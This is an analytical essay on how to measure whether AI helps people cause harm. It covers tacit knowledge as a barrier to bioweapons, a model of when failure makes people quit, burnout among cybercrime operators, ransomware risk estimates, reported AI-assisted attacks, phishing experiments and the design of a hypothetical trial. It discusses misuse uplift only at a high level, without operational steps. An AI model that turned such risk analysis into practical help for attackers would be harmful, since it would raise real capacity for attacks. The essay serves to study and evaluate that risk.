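The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes the most developed case that a lack of knowledge, not of persistence, is the main barrier to biological weapons. *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) argues from the history of the American and Soviet programmes that gathering information and expertise does not guarantee success. For a later book, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed scientists from both programmes and studied archives.

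Her article *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, applies the argument to AI. Its main example is a Soviet plant in Kazakhstan that received detailed protocols and samples for a weapon designed elsewhere. The plant's staff could not produce the weapon until scientists from the original institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site took years more. The plant had professional staff and state backing, so lack of effort does not plausibly explain the delay.

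Ben Ouagrham-Gormley distinguishes several kinds of tacit knowledge. Individuals have skills, some of which they can't describe because they don't know they are using them. Teams have knowledge that no single member has, and it tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Organisations have habits of working that help or hinder learning, and secrecy usually makes those habits worse. A chatbot can pass on only what somebody can put into words, and she argues that a novice can't tell when its advice is wrong. In Active Site's laboratory trial, many people never corrected their wrong plans, which fits that concern.

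Those wrong plans also support the other side of the dispute. If novices failed partly because a model gave them bad advice that anyone could have checked at a computer, then the knowledge they lacked was not tacit, and a better model could supply it. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that written instructions alone are unlikely to turn a novice into an expert, but they point out that a novice who gets repeated feedback from AI might become skilled enough to be dangerous without becoming an expert. Revill and Jefferson had already argued that information technology was partly eroding the barriers created by the need for tacit knowledge.

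Both sides of this dispute think missing knowledge stops people, but they disagree about whether AI can provide it. That depends partly on whether people can learn hands-on skills alone. Olvera says in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skills come from mentorship. If so, someone without a mentor may never acquire them, however long they persist, and giving up makes little difference to whether the project fails. Persistence matters much more if practice is enough to learn these skills.

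Active Site's trial provides some evidence that practice can be enough, since more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells. But most people failed at the other core tasks, and nobody had to combine the tasks into a single project, so the trial provides little evidence about shared knowledge. Workers at the Soviet plant were trying to manufacture a weapon, which may require forms of organisation that a smaller project doesn't.

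### When failure makes people quit

Lack of knowledge can also cause people to give up, because repeated failure is a good reason to think that a task is impossible. Suppose someone starts out believing there is an even chance that a step is beyond them. If it isn't, each attempt has a 30% chance of working. After n failures, they should put the chance that they can do it at

0.7ⁿ / (0.7ⁿ + 1)

Suppose that people who can do the task still fail 70% of their attempts. The probability that someone can do it then falls from 50% at the start to 19% after four failures. If everyone quits after four failures, 24% of the people who can do the task will give up before they succeed, because 0.7⁴ is 0.24.

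Now suppose that AI correctly explains half of all failures, and that people quit only after four failures they can't explain. Each attempt then has a 30% chance of success, a 35% chance of an explained failure and a 35% chance of an unexplained one. Explained failures don't count towards quitting, so the chance of four unexplained failures before a success is

(0.35 / 0.65)⁴

or about 8%. AI has cut the share who wrongly give up from 24% to 8%, even if its explanations never make the next attempt more likely to work.

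In this example, AI provides knowledge, and all of the extra successes come from people who would otherwise have given up. Someone who interviewed the people who quit without AI could correctly attribute their failure to either giving up or lacking knowledge. The effect depends on the AI's explanations being sound.

The example also helps explain why biological attacks are so rare. Danzig and colleagues offered a rule of thumb that makers of conventional bombs need days, chemists weeks, biologists months and nuclear terrorists years. A longer project gives people more chances to quit, but it is usually also harder. Biological attacks would therefore be rare whether people give up or lack knowledge, so their rarity can't be used to choose between the two explanations.

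### Boredom in cybercrime

People also give up on projects that are working. In *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, Collier, Clayton and colleagues studied the people who keep illegal online services running. They held eleven interview sessions with people who ran "booter" services, which customers pay to knock a website or somebody's internet connection offline. They then looked for the same themes in chat channels and in a collection of more than 70 million posts from 25 cybercrime forums.

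Most of the work was dull. Operators kept servers running, answered complaints and replaced accounts that payment companies had closed. Some liked this at first because they could earn money while playing video games, but they often burned out later. One had run a service for almost a year before he "lost all motivation" and left. Hackers also gave the work little respect, so operators had few other rewards to keep them going.

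In *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, a summary on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, the researchers say that people are far more likely to leave cybercrime work through burnout than through the justice system. The people who burned out had neither failed nor lacked knowledge, so they are the clearest evidence for the premise that quitting limits harm.

The study doesn't measure how many people leave or how common each reason is, though. The interviewees volunteered, spoke English and ran one kind of service, and some may have found it easier to say they were bored than to admit they were frightened or losing money. Collier and colleagues add that established criminal groups may work differently. The operators had also helped customers carry out attacks before they left, so quitting shortened the harm but did not prevent it.

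The findings suggest that AI could increase harm without teaching anyone to hack. According to Collier and colleagues, operators mostly lacked the technical skill to automate their routine work. An AI agent could do some of that work, so people who would have burned out after a year might carry on. AI-assisted attacks rose in 2026, but the rise could come from new attackers, attackers working faster or attackers staying longer. Collier and colleagues also think shutting services down may work better than critics assume, because having to rebuild them makes a tedious job worse.

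### Motorcycle helmets and small obstacles

Research on theft provides the best numbers on how a small obstacle affects crime. In August 1980, West Germany introduced on-the-spot fines for riding a motorcycle without a helmet, so a thief who had not brought one was likely to attract attention. *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement* (Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott, 1989) found that by 1986 the rate of theft per registered motorcycle had fallen by more than 60%.

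Earlier laws that required helmets but set no penalty had made no difference to theft. Thefts also fell after helmet laws in other places. In London they dropped by 24% in a year, from 5,280 to 3,997. In a Dutch survey, the share of people reporting a motorcycle theft fell from 10.0% to 6.4%. *Role of Helmet Laws in Preventing Motorcycle Theft in Madras, India* (Natarajan and Clarke, 1994) found a reduction in that city too.

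Theft was still possible under the helmet law, since a helmet is cheap and anyone can carry one. Mayhew and colleagues suggest that the law mainly stopped people who took a motorcycle on impulse, for fun or to get home at night. A professional thief would bring a helmet. Because thefts fell so much, the researchers thought that perhaps most had been impulsive.

Critics argue that this sort of prevention only causes displacement, meaning that offenders turn to other targets or crimes. Mayhew and colleagues looked for displacement in the crimes they considered the closest substitutes.

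| West Germany, 1980 to 1986 | Change in yearly thefts |
|---|---|
| Motorcycles | About 100,000 fewer |
| Cars | About 6,000 more |
| Bicycles | Over 50,000 fewer |

Car theft had been rising at a similar rate before the fines. Bicycle theft jumped in 1981 and 1982 before falling, and changes in insurance may have led people to report fewer thefts. All other forms of theft together rose by 21%, or about 400,000, an increase large enough to hide thefts by some displaced motorcycle thieves. Mayhew and colleagues think most of these thieves would not have switched to a crime such as mugging, which involves violence and different risks. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing notes that cars were a poor substitute because a thief has to break into them and may find them less exciting.

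Displacement sometimes happens. When new cars in Britain got steering locks in 1971, thefts of older cars without them increased. Mayhew and colleagues conclude that offenders are most likely to switch when another crime serves the same purpose without much more risk or effort. Aum's reliance on chemical weapons after its biological weapons failed fits that pattern.

If small obstacles stop many people, removing obstacles might encourage many. AI could have that effect on crimes people commit on impulse, such as harassment or simple fraud. But the helmet law raised both the effort of theft and the risk of getting caught, while AI may reduce only the effort. It would also be a mistake to apply the 60% figure to people planning a mass attack, because someone prepared to spend nine months on a plot is more like a thief who plans ahead and brings a helmet.

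### Where the premise holds

| Kind of harm | Evidence that giving up limits it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Impulsive theft | Strong | A minor obstacle prevented most motorcycle thefts, with little visible displacement |
| Low-skilled cybercrime services | Fairly strong | Operators describe leaving work they could do, but nobody has counted them |
| Skilled hacking | Untested | Trials have recorded success and speed, not how long people persist unpaid |
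| Chemical attacks | Mixed | Aum persisted and succeeded, but many attackers used chemicals that needed little work |
| Biological weapons made by organised groups | Weak | Aum and the Soviet plant persisted and still lacked essential skills |
| Biological weapons made by someone alone | Untested | People who quit early rarely appear in any record |

The conclusion about biological weapons could change as AI improves, because persistence matters more once people have the knowledge to succeed. In the earlier example of a six-step project, 13% of capable people finish, or 33% if AI halves their chance of quitting after a failure. If only 50 of every 1,000 people who start have the necessary knowledge, halving the chance of quitting raises the number who finish from about 7 to 17. If a better model gave the other 950 that knowledge, the same change would raise the number who finish from 133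 to 335. This assumes they lack only knowledge and not equipment or materials, which AI can't provide.

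## Which measures best predict real harm?

A trial cannot ethically let people carry out a harmful project to see how many succeed, so every endpoint in an AI assistance trial is a surrogate for real harm. Medicine has relied on surrogates for decades, and at least one that seemed sensible led to a serious mistake.

### A drug that fixed the symptom

After a heart attack, people whose hearts often produce extra beats are more likely to die. In the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppress these beats, reasoning that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. It enrolled people whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed, and randomly assigned them to keep taking the drug or switch to a placebo.

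Encainide and flecainide corrected the symptom they were given to treat but more than doubled the death rate. Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that 63 of the 755 people on the drugs had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

Extra heartbeats predicted who would die. But the drugs also affected survival in another way, probably by triggering fatal heart rhythms, and this effect could not be detected by counting extra beats.

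In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice had set out what would make a surrogate trustworthy. It has to predict the outcome, and it has to capture the treatment's whole effect on that outcome. Once a researcher knows someone's result on the surrogate, learning which treatment the person had should add nothing:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

where the bar means "given". The suppression of extra beats failed this test. Among people whose beats a drug had suppressed, those who went on taking it were more likely to die.

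The success rate in a paid trial can also fail to predict real harm. In the earlier model of a six-step project, halving the chance of quitting greatly raised the share of people who finished when they were free to quit, but made no difference when nobody could quit. Two people who both succeeded in the trial could therefore have different chances of finishing outside it, depending on whether they had AI.

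Prentice's standard is hard to meet, so medical researchers often check instead, across many trials, whether treatments with a large effect on the surrogate also have a large effect on the outcome. Sargent and colleagues did this in 2005 with 18 trials and more than 20,000 colon cancer patients. Treatments that prevented more recurrences within three years also tended to keep more people alive at five years, so later trials could report results sooner.

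That method needs trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. No such trials exist for biological attacks, and nobody should run one, so researchers have to rely on judgement. For example, the forecasters who considered Active Site's trial expected a large rise in success to bring a much smaller rise in the chance of a human-caused outbreak. They may have thought that beginners would cause few such outbreaks, or that much of the effect would disappear outside the laboratory.

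METR notes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real effects. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed warned that finding no uplift on one route to harm doesn't rule out uplift on others. The practitioner also suggested asking specialists, before a trial begins, how well its tasks represent the real ones. Asking beforehand prevents their answers from depending on whether they like the result.

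### What harm depends on

Researchers who can't validate a surrogate can still work out which part of the risk it informs. In a simple equation,

expected harm = people who start × chance of finishing × attempts per person × harm per success

An attempt here means a whole project or attack, and the chance of finishing applies to each attempt. Doubling any one term doubles the expected harm.

| Term | Measures that inform it | What can go wrong |
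|---|---|---|
| People who start | Perceived effort | Trials recruit people who have already agreed to do the task |
| Chance of finishing | Success rate, error recovery, persistence | Pay and fixed schedules hide quitting |
| Attempts per person | Time to completion, persistence over months or years | People may not use the time they save to make more attempts |
| Harm per success | None of the five directly | Researchers need a separate score for quality or severity |

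In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people consider a project that each would attempt only once. The shares who start are invented, and the shares who finish come from the quitting model.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share who start | 2% | 4% |
| People who start | 20 | 40 |
| Share of those who finish | 13% | 33% |
| Expected completions | 2.7 | 13.4 |

AI doubles the number of people who start and multiplies their chance of finishing by about 2.5, so completions, calculated from unrounded shares, rise fivefold. A trial whose participants had all started and could not quit would show neither change.

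The example assumes that the extra people who start are as capable and committed as the others, but people who start only because AI makes a project look easy may be less so. If the extra 20 were half as likely to finish as the others, total completions would fall from 13.4 to about 10.

The ratio between the two columns doesn't depend on how many people consider the project. But deciding on safeguards also requires the absolute number, which a trial can't provide.

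### Where risk models get their numbers

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the same four terms for nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing (messages that trick people into clicking a link or revealing information) to espionage by states. Its companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains that the estimates rely on expert judgement because historical data are scarce.

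One of the nine scenarios involves ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In this scenario, groups of about ten people use a particular method to attack small and medium-sized companies. Murray and colleagues estimated that without AI, about 10 such groups would each make 200 attempts a year, with a 10% chance of technical success per attempt. That makes 200 successful attacks a year, and they assumed that victims pay in about 30% of them.

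The figure of 10 groups comes from a series of assumptions. Murray and colleagues started with about 700 affiliates, the individuals and groups who carry out attacks with ransomware that others supply. They assumed that 200 of these were ten-person groups, then narrowed that number by the size of company attacked, the type of extortion and the method of gaining access. They give a plausible range of 1 to 40 groups.

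For the 200 attempts, they combined three estimates. A group of ten could probably manage about 150 attacks a year, while records of past successes implied 350. The third estimate assumed that a group needs about one ransom a month to cover its costs and stay motivated. With a 10% chance of technical success and a 30% chance of payment, that takes

12 / (0.1 × 0.3) = 400

attempts a year. The attackers' persistence therefore entered the model as a guess about morale. Murray and colleagues settled on 200, giving most weight to what a group could manage.

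The number of attempts also depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. Murray and colleagues cite a figure of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, or about 160,000 for each of 3,000 attackers. That figure probably includes every deceptive email or automated scan, whereas their own estimate works out to 20 attempts per attacker. Researchers who measure the time to complete a whole attack should not combine that result with a count of emails.

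When attackers fail to prepare an attack, Murray and colleagues count this as fewer attempts, so their model has no separate term for plans abandoned early.

Nine security experts estimated how each term in the ransomware scenario would change if AI could solve certain test problems. For the other eight scenarios, the estimates came from an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different experts. The model also made estimates for the ransomware scenario, for comparison with the humans. Its estimates of probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected a much larger rise in total risk than the model did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

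With the AI of 2025, estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell in the other two, perhaps partly because the AI estimator gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which lowered the averages.

Murray and colleagues used logarithms, which turn a product into a sum, to divide each change in risk among the four terms. By the same method, 43% of the fivefold rise in the hypothetical example above comes from more people starting and 57% from more of them finishing. No term was consistently the largest contributor across the nine cyberattack scenarios, and attempts per attacker was never the largest in any of them. The AI estimator's reasons for this included the risk of attracting the police and a lack of infrastructure for more attacks.

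This is weak evidence against treating saved time as the main danger, because most of the estimates came from a language model judging AI systems that are now out of date. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Ideally, they would measure AI's effect on attacks in controlled trials, but such trials are expensive and can't include elite state hackers or future AI systems.

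### The rise in AI-assisted attacks

Cybercrime is common enough for changes to be visible. In November 2026, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using AI agents with software designed for testing an organisation's own defences.

In *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the officials said that none of the attacks was novel, but that attackers had changed "how quickly and persistently" they could work, and at low cost. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that, in the NCSC's view, the tools offered nothing a typical attacker could not already get, but worked faster than people, searched exhaustively and learned from failures immediately.

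In the risk equation, this account mostly describes more attempts per person. A trial of whether skilled attackers could exploit these familiar weaknesses might have found similar success rates with and without AI. Measuring the time or cost of each attack would probably have given better warning.

Much of the persistence in these attacks comes from the software. Johnson describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker gave an agent only rudimentary instructions, and it broke in after 90 minutes. A person who would have given up after ten failures may never see them if an agent is making the attempts. A trial could capture this effect by counting attempts per hour of the person's own work, but would miss it by recording only how long people keep trying.

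The NCSC's account is not an experiment, so other changes could have contributed to the rise. Its officials mention cheap open models and people who illegally resell access to other models. Attackers may be doing more because AI became cheaper and easier to get, even if it didn't become more capable. The ready-made attack software may also matter as much as the models inside it.

Old, neglected systems make all of this easier and help explain why so many attacks succeed. They don't help explain why attacks rose in September, because organisations had already neglected them for years.

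Defenders may have added to the problem by fixing so many flaws. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that major technology companies now fix hundreds in a single update. Attackers can learn about a flaw from an update before everyone has installed it. Murray and colleagues cite British government figures that attack methods often circulate within a week of an update, while 10% of devices may still lack it four months later. If AI helps defenders find more flaws, attacks could rise for a while even if attackers don't use AI.

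Better detection may also explain part of the rise. The new tools leave many traces, so defenders who know what to look for will identify more attacks as AI-assisted.

The timing is also slightly puzzling. In early November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered flaws, but three weeks later the NCSC reported a rise going back to September. Both could be true if attackers were mainly using old flaws, or if victims' reports took weeks to arrive.

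Even if AI caused the whole rise in incidents, the count doesn't show whether new attackers have appeared or existing ones are attacking more often. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals, which fits the second explanation. But the agency's assessment of AI's abilities is changing quickly. In December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), so its comment that the autumn's tools offered nothing new may not apply to later tools.

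### What phishing experiments measured

Experiments on phishing can measure both what an attack costs and how its targets respond. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent emails to 101 people who had signed up for a study. Some received a generic email, and others one based on public information about them.

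| Who wrote the email | Share who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Generic email | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI with a person checking | 56% |

The experts took about half an hour per email, while a person checking the AI's work took about three minutes. The experts therefore got about one click per hour of work, and the person using AI got about eleven. A researcher who compared only success rates would have concluded that AI made no difference to an expert.

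AI mainly saved time for experts. For someone who could otherwise send only generic emails, it would mainly improve results, raising the success rate from 12% to 54%. Whether AI mainly saves time or improves results can therefore depend on the user's skill.

Each group had only about 25 people, so the true click rates for AI and the experts could differ considerably. Clicking a link is also an indirect measure of harm, since many people who click will not reveal a password or lose money.

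IBM reported a larger test in 2023 among employees of a healthcare company. A phishing email written by IBM's specialists got clicks from 14% of recipients, compared with 11% for one written by ChatGPT. The specialists took about 16 hours and ChatGPT took five minutes. The specialists' email had the higher success rate, but few criminals would pay for 16 hours of skilled work to gain three percentage points.

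For someone with H hours to spend and plenty of targets, the expected number of successes is

H × p / t

where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and t is the person's own time per attempt. Halving t is worth as much as doubling p. When targets are scarce, p matters more, because the person will run out of targets before running out of time. Murray and colleagues thought that ransomware groups had no shortage of small companies to attack, and that what limited them was hands-on work.

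The formula leaves out harm per success. Mass-produced generic emails take almost no time each, so they would easily score higher than tailored ones on clicks per hour. Criminals still write tailored emails because some victims are worth much more than others.

### Ranking the measures

Nobody has validated any of the five measures against real harm, so the ranking below is a judgement. It separates rare projects that could kill many people from crimes that one person can repeat many times.

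| Measure | Rank for rare catastrophic projects | Rank for frequent, repeatable crime |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 1 | 2 |
| Error recovery | 2 | 5 |
| Persistence | 3 | 3 |
| Perceived effort | 4 | 4 |
| Time to completion | 5 | 1 |

### Rare catastrophic projects

**Success rate.** Someone planning a mass attack may make only one serious attempt, so it matters a great deal whether that attempt can work. Success on the whole task is the most direct test of whether AI supplies something essential that the person lacked. Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme, for example, failed because it lacked essential skills. But when nearly everyone in a trial fails, researchers also need to record how far people get.

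**Error recovery.** A long project gives people many chances to make a mistake, and one uncorrected mistake can waste all the work that follows. Recovery ranks above persistence here because persistence alone would not have been enough for the people in the cloning task who ended with the wrong pieces of DNA.

**Persistence** has the least certain place in the ranking. In the hypothetical example, the whole fivefold rise came from people starting and not quitting, so persistence might rank first for a capable person working alone. But people who quit early rarely appear in any record, so nobody knows how many capable people give up.

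**Perceived effort** is the only measure that gives much indication of how many people would start a task, and doubling the number who start is as dangerous as doubling the chance of finishing. However, no trial has shown that people who rate a task as easier are more likely to take on a similar one. Participants usually rate a task after doing it, whereas someone deciding whether to start can go only by how hard they expect it to be.

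A shorter time to completion matters little to a patient person, unless the police are already looking for them or AI shortens the project so much that they have far fewer chances to give up.

### Frequent, repeatable crime

**Time to completion** limits how many attempts a person can make, and both the phishing experiments and the NCSC's account suggest that AI affects it most clearly. It should count only the time the person spends working. The main objection to this measure is that Murray and colleagues found attempts per attacker never contributed most to the rise in risk. Faster attacks can also be easier to detect.

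**Success rate** ranks second. Doubling it raises harm as much as doubling the number of attempts, but many attackers can already exploit familiar weaknesses, so AI has less room to improve their results. It may deserve first place for beginners. It would also matter more if AI let criminals attack larger and better-defended targets, where each success does more damage. Murray and colleagues found no clear sign of this for ransomware, but some indication of it for attacks on infrastructure.

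**Persistence.** An operator who stays in business for two years instead of one can do twice as much harm. The best evidence that persistence matters is that people have left cybercrime services out of boredom. Within a single attack, human persistence matters less than it used to, because AI agents can keep trying after a person would have given up.

Motorcycle thefts fell after the German helmet law, which suggests that making a crime easier could attract many impulsive offenders. But nobody knows whether lower ratings of perceived effort on a questionnaire would predict an increase in offenders.

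Error recovery matters much less to a criminal with many possible victims than to someone who wants the records of one particular hospital, because the criminal can move on to another victim when an attack fails. Suppose a fresh attempt takes four hours and has a 10% chance of success. Spending four hours repairing a failed attempt is then worthwhile only if the repair has a better than 10% chance of working.

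## How would a trial that measures difficulty be run?

Researchers could measure difficulty by giving people a harmless task that takes weeks, letting them stop whenever they like, and recording every attempt. The trial described here is hypothetical and its results are invented, but most of its features come from earlier trials or published advice.

### Building a radio

Participants have ten weeks to build a radio from a box of loose parts, some of which they don't need. They get a goal but no instructions. The six steps are winding a coil, making it tune, detecting a signal, amplifying it, receiving a strong station and receiving a weak one. At each step, participants plug their work into a test device, which records every attempt and whether it passed. A radio can stay silent because of a bad plan or a bad joint, so participants have to work out why it failed, much as beginners do in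 a laboratory.

Participants work in a workshop that is open every evening and weekend, with no timetable. At home, people in the control group could ask their own chatbots. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expects more cheating in AI trials than in drug trials, where a control group usually can't get the drug. The researchers therefore keep the parts in the workshop, supply laptops that block other AI tools and put the groups in separate rooms. Participants could still consult AI between visits, so at the end the researchers offer an amnesty to anyone who admits it, as some of the practitioners suggested.

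The workshop also helps researchers tell participants who give up on the task from those who drop out of the study. If someone stops answering messages but keeps coming in, the test device still records their progress.

The AI group uses one fixed version of a model so that it is clear which model the result describes. Another practitioner noticed the same model refusing more requests after an update, and in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, participants gained access to two new models partway through. The fixed version may be out of date by the time the researchers publish.

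The task also has to be the right difficulty. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend one that almost nobody can complete without AI, so that any help is easy to see. That works if AI helps a great many people, but otherwise it risks a floor effect. It is safer to run a pilot and adjust the task until about 30% of people finish without AI.

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend letting people try later steps after failing an earlier one. If this happened during the ten weeks, participants who were about to quit would carry on. Researchers can instead wait until someone has given up or run out of time, then supply a working version of the missing part and pay them to try the later steps. This would show which steps are hardest, although the people who accept may be more motivated than those who refuse.

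### Putting a price on AI's help

Everyone receives $150 for joining and answering a short weekly questionnaire, and keeps it even if they give up on the radio. Participants aren't paid by the hour, because that would give them a reason to stay whether or not AI was helping them. Those who finish also get a bonus, which the researchers randomly set at $100 or $500. Participants learn the amount only after joining, because advertising a $500 bonus would attract different people than advertising a $100 bonus.

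| Share who finish | $100 bonus | $500 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 20% | 40% |
| With AI | 35% | 55% |

AI raises the share who finish by 15 percentage points at either bonus, while an extra $400 raises it by 20 points. If each extra dollar has the same effect, the payment equivalent to AI is

(15 / 20) × $400 = $300

A person without AI who is offered a $400 bonus is as likely to finish as a person with AI who is offered a $100 bonus. Researchers could use these bonus amounts to compare tasks with very different success rates.

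The calculation fails if money has little effect. Most of the Chalmers students who attacked their university's network said the prize made no difference to them. In a group like that, the bonus would have an effect close to zero, and dividing by it would give a huge, meaningless figure. The $300 also applies only to these participants and this radio, so it doesn't measure what AI would be worth to someone planning an attack, who may care far more about the goal than about a few hundred dollars.

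A second method is to ask people for the smallest payment they would accept to work another two-hour session. The computer then draws a price at random. If the price is at least what the person asked for, they do the session and receive that price. Otherwise they get nothing extra and can continue or stop. People do best by answering honestly, because asking for too much could make them miss a session they would have been glad to do, and asking for too little could commit them to one that pays less than they would want. Economists call this the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method. The researchers would carry out the draw for only one person in twenty, so that the payments barely affect how many people finish.

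In the earlier example, another session feels as bad as losing $60 to the person without AI and $40 to the person with it. The hope of succeeding is worth $50 to each of them, so the person without AI asks for $10 to continue, and the person with AI would continue for nothing. Their answers differ by only $10, although AI has made the session less unpleasant by the equivalent of $20. To measure the full difference, researchers have to ask people who would continue for nothing how much they would need to be paid to skip the session. They should also ask people who have quit how much they would want to return, since otherwise the average covers only the most persistent people.

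These prices depend on both how unpleasant the work feels and how hopeful people are. Someone may ask for less because AI has made the work easier, or because it has made them overconfident.

### Taking AI away halfway through

A third group can use AI for five weeks and then loses access, as a user would if a provider banned them. All participants agree beforehand that their access may change, but none of them know whether or when it will.

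The two groups that start with AI are alike until the sixth week, so any later difference between them comes from losing it. Comparing people who lose AI with people who never had it takes more care, because AI may have kept some less able people going who would otherwise have quit by then. If researchers compare only the people still working, the group that lost AI may look worse because it includes more of these less able people. Researchers can avoid this by comparing everyone who started in each group, including those who quit early.

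That comparison shows whether people who have AI for five weeks and are then banned from using it are more or less likely to finish than people who never have it. It doesn't isolate the discouragement of losing AI, because the earlier help also affects whether people finish.

### How many people the trial needs

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI, a tenth of the usual level. Keeping 90% power at that threshold raises the multiplier in the earlier sample-size formula from 8.56, which assumed a one-sided threshold of 5%, to 16.7, so each group needs nearly twice as many people.

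| What researchers want to detect | Assumed difference | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of AI on finishing | 30% against 45% | 340 |
| Effect of the larger bonus on finishing | 27.5% against 47.5% | 190 |
| Effect of AI on quitting after a failure | 10% against 5% | 110 |
| Effect of AI on the price of another session | $20, when prices typically vary by $40 | 135 |
| Effect of losing AI on finishing | 45% against 35% | 795 |
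| Whether AI's effect depends on the bonus | 15 points | 1,360 |

The figure for quitting is low because each person provides several observations, one for each failure. Researchers need about 920 failures in each group, and people in the earlier six-step model fail nearly nine times on average before they finish or quit. The calculation assumes that everyone is equally patient. If they aren't, the least patient leave first, and the estimate becomes harder to interpret.

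The last row uses the guidelines' rule of thumb that detecting an interaction takes about four times as many people as detecting a main effect. An interaction here would mean that AI helps more at one bonus than at the other. The fourfold figure applies when the two effects are the same size, and an interaction half as large as the main effect would take sixteen times as many people.

With 340 people in each of the three groups, or 1,020 in total, the trial could reliably detect AI's effect on finishing, quitting and prices. It would have only about a 45% chance of detecting the effect of losing AI. The estimate of the equivalent payment would also be imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about $150 to $550.

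Even this would be a large trial by current standards. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000.

Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest a different rule for the minimum size of the group with AI, which is one divided by the chance that an attacker would give up after a recent failure. If that chance is 1%, the group should have at least 100 people. But when something happens to 1% of people, a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including even one of them. The rule may suit a descriptive study, but it doesn't suit one that tests whether AI changes how often people quit.

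### Counting people who stop

Researchers also have to decide beforehand how to count people who give up. This decision is part of defining the trial's estimand, a precise statement of what the trial is trying to estimate. Giving up on the radio is an intercurrent event, which is something that happens after treatment starts and changes what the outcome means. The drug regulators and companies in the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) agreed on five options for handling such events in a 2019 guideline, E9(R1). The guideline treats losing contact with a participant separately, as a problem of missing data.

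Suppose each group has 100 people. Without AI, 60 give up, and 30 of the other 40 finish. With AI, 40 give up, and 45 of the other 60 finish.

| ICH option | What it estimates | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite variable | Share who finish, counting anyone who gives up as a failure | 30% | 45% |
| Treatment policy | Share who finish, whatever happens along the way | 30% | 45% |
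| Hypothetical | Share who would finish if nobody could give up | 75% | 75% |
| While on treatment | Progress up to the point where people stop | 0.4 steps per visit | 0.4 steps per visit |
| Principal stratum | Share who finish among people who would keep going with or without AI | 75% | 63% to 100% |

The first two options differ only if someone gives up but later finishes. A treatment policy estimate counts that person as a success, while a composite that treats giving up as final does not. The treatment policy option is also the natural way to handle people who ignore the AI or secretly use another one, since it keeps them in their randomly assigned group.

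The hypothetical estimate in the table is based on the same assumption as censoring, that people who gave up would have done as well as those who stayed. On that assumption, AI makes no difference, even though 50% more people finish with it than without it.

The principal stratum estimate has a wide range because nobody can see who would have kept going both with and without AI. If AI never makes anyone quit, 40 of the 60 people who kept going with AI would also have kept going without it. Those 40 could include anywhere from 25 to 40 of the 45 people who finished. AI could therefore have made this group less likely to finish or much more likely.

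The composite estimate suits a forecast about someone working alone, and the hypothetical estimate suits a forecast about a paid team. Researchers can report both if they say in advance which is the main result.

The guidelines for AI trials also recommend measuring effort, for example by logging active and idle time, questions to the AI and revisions. They treat differences in effort partly as something to correct for, since people with AI might do better only because they tried harder, and advise reporting results with and without an adjustment for time. In a trial about misuse, the adjusted result could be badly misleading, because if AI helps people finish by persuading them to put in more hours, adjusting for hours removes the effect the researchers wanted to find.

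### Ranking outcomes with the win ratio

Researchers who want one result that reflects finishing, progress and persistence could use the win ratio. Pocock and colleagues proposed it in 2012 for heart trials, where a death matters more than a stay in hospital. They compare every person in one group with every person in the other on the most important outcome, and move to the next outcome only if the pair is tied.

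For the radio task, two people could be compared first on whether they finished. If both finished, the faster one would rank higher. If neither did, the one who passed more steps would rank higher, with ties broken by how long each kept trying. Here are three people from each group.

| Person | Group | Result | Last week at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | With AI | Finished | 6 |
| Ben | With AI | Passed 4 steps | 7 |
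| Cal | With AI | Passed 2 steps | 10 |
| Dee | Without AI | Finished | 5 |
| Eli | Without AI | Passed 3 steps | 8 |
| Fay | Without AI | Passed 2 steps | 3 |

There are nine pairs. Ana beats Eli and Fay because she finished, but loses to Dee, who finished faster. Ben loses to Dee but beats Eli and Fay, who passed fewer steps. Cal loses to Dee and Eli but beats Fay because Cal persisted longer. The AI group has five wins and four losses, a win ratio of 1.25, although the success rate is one in three for both groups.

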